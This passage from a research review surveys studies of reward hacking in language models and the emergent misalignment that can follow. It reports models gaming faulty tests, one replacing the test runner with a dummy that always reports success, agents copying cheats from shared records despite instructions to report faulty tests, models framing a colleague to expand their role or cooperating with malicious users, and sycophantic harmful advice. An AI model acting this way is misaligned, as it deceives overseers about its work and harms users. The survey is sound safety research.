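In the cases discussed so far, the generator has learned to exploit a particular evaluator. Learning to cheat on tests may also make a model behave badly elsewhere, which is more worrying. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize its results. Anthropic trained models in real coding environments from its own production and found strong, consistent misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Three remedies worked:

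- preventing the cheating
- making safety training more varied
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. Its 103 coding problems had incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the prompt described ways to do it. The paper then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could invent a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role.

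Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat, and a version of the environment without the loopholes produced less of it. Since that version changed only what the evaluator rewarded, the result is good evidence that an evaluator's flaw can produce harmful behavior in settings where that evaluator isn't used. However, the harm occurred in invented scenarios, and another language model judged it.

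Other attempts found less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute studied four open models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but wider misalignment was patchy. A 7-billion-parameter model framed its colleague 65% of the time in one run but 39% in a second run with a different random seed, and the rates on most other tests were below 10%. The same model also became slightly more misaligned when the team removed the loopholes, so cheating doesn't explain all of the increase.

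Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments without telling the models about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar coding environments. But on the misalignment tests that Anthropic had used, they scored about the same as before training.

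| Study | How the models learned of the loopholes | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | From prompts or synthetic documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | From prompts, and in some runs also documents | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | From prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | By trial and error | Almost none |

One possible explanation is that documents and prompts about reward hacking present it as a single trait, which the model associates with bad characters. A model that finds many separate tricks by itself may learn only those tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this plausible, but the studies also differ in their models, environments and length of training. Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples instead, replicating an earlier experiment with insecure code,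 so the models aren't immune to misalignment.

Fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking has also given mixed results. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on invented conversations in which an assistant games its instructions. The models went on to game new tasks, but only some became misaligned in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that skipped tests, altered them or hard-coded their answers. The model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the paper concluded from separate tests for deception that reward hacking causes some misaligned behavior.

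The evidence supports a link between a flawed evaluator and a more harmful generator, but doesn't show that the link always holds. How far the harmful behavior spreads seems to depend heavily on the generator and on how it comes to represent its own behavior.

### Cheating that spreads after a correct verdict

Even without training, an evaluator's mistakes can change what generators propose if the generators see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents (counting each working session as one). The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

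Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, the model cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model's weights never changed, so the accepted cheat influenced the agents only through the text they read.

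Vaid then kept the cheat the same and varied the verdict. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

This last result suggests that a correct verdict isn't enough to stop cheating from spreading. A rejected program stays in the record, where the next agent can see how to pass the faulty test. An "accepted" label also works as permission, which may explain why cheating spreads further after acceptance than after rejection. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

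The reviewer still keeps a cheat out of the final output when it judges correctly. If 34% of submissions are cheats and the reviewer approves one cheat in 172, about 0.2% of all submissions are approved cheats. But the reviewer now has to catch far more cheats, and the system has fewer legitimate programs to choose from.

Changing the generator made a large difference. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result doesn't establish that one company's models are generally safer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce a cheating agent and studied how its behavior spread to other agents. According to Vaid, it found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

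The spread also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. These results all concern cheating on programming tests, not harm to users.

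Azarbal reports that training on perfectly labeled outcomes can still increase reward hacking, even when the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. The answers were generated under one prompt, and the model was trained on them under another. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* later analyzed the reasoning behind these answers and found that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Labels based only on whether the final answer is right can't filter out such reasoning, so the model may learn it along with the answer.

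### Repairing the generator while the flaw remains

If a generator has learned an evaluator's errors, fixing the evaluator isn't enough to correct the generator. The opposite question is whether a repaired or safer generator can withstand a flawed evaluator.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with the same simulated user as the evaluator. Half of the users rewarded answers that told them what they wanted to hear. In one harmful example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and a trained 8-billion-parameter model answers, "Go for it!"

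When the models acted as a life coach, larger ones learned to behave less harmfully towards these users than smaller ones did (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). When they gave advice as a general assistant, larger ones learned to behave more harmfully (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues trace the reversal to features such as the role the prompt assigns and whether a model has to infer which users it can exploit. A more capable generator may find a safe way to please the user, or it may be better at identifying which users to flatter.

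They also found that a model's earlier safety training offers some protection if the model learns only from its own answers. Reinforcement learning can't reward a harmful answer the model never writes. Training on answers from elsewhere bypasses this protection. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' result, where fewer than 200 of another model's cheats made a large difference.

Other methods change how the generator learns from a flawed reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) keeps training updates close to directions seen in clean training, which substantially delays reward hacking without changing the reward. Recontextualization, which Azarbal also describes, generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then reinforces them under a more permissive one, so the model learns to behave well even when the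 prompt would tolerate cheating.

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else a model learns from cheating, rather than to prevent the cheating. In experiments by Jose and Stastny, models trained this way still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

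The benefits of inoculation also vary. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated cheating on the number puzzles once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

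Moya and colleagues prove that none of these methods can come with a general guarantee if the flawed verifier is the only source of information. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, and only one kind is right. The training record is the same whichever kind that is, so any correction based on the record that makes the wrong kind rarer would make the right kind rarer if the other kind were right.

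Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers and push the generator away from the errors the audits find. Their small language model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, compared with 2.2% without audits, using the same flawed verifier. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. The repair changes the generator, but the audits act as a second, better evaluator. The clean training set in the number-puzzle experiment also depended on a better evaluator, because somebody had to know which solutions were cheats before removing them.

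Further training can also undo a one-time repair to the generator. In the best-of-16 example, if the generator is reset to its original 1% exploit rate, two more rounds against the same evaluator bring the rate back to 92%. Cutting the rate a thousandfold, to one exploit in 100,000 draws, delays the increase, but exploits still make up 4% of answers after three rounds, 48% after four and almost all after five.
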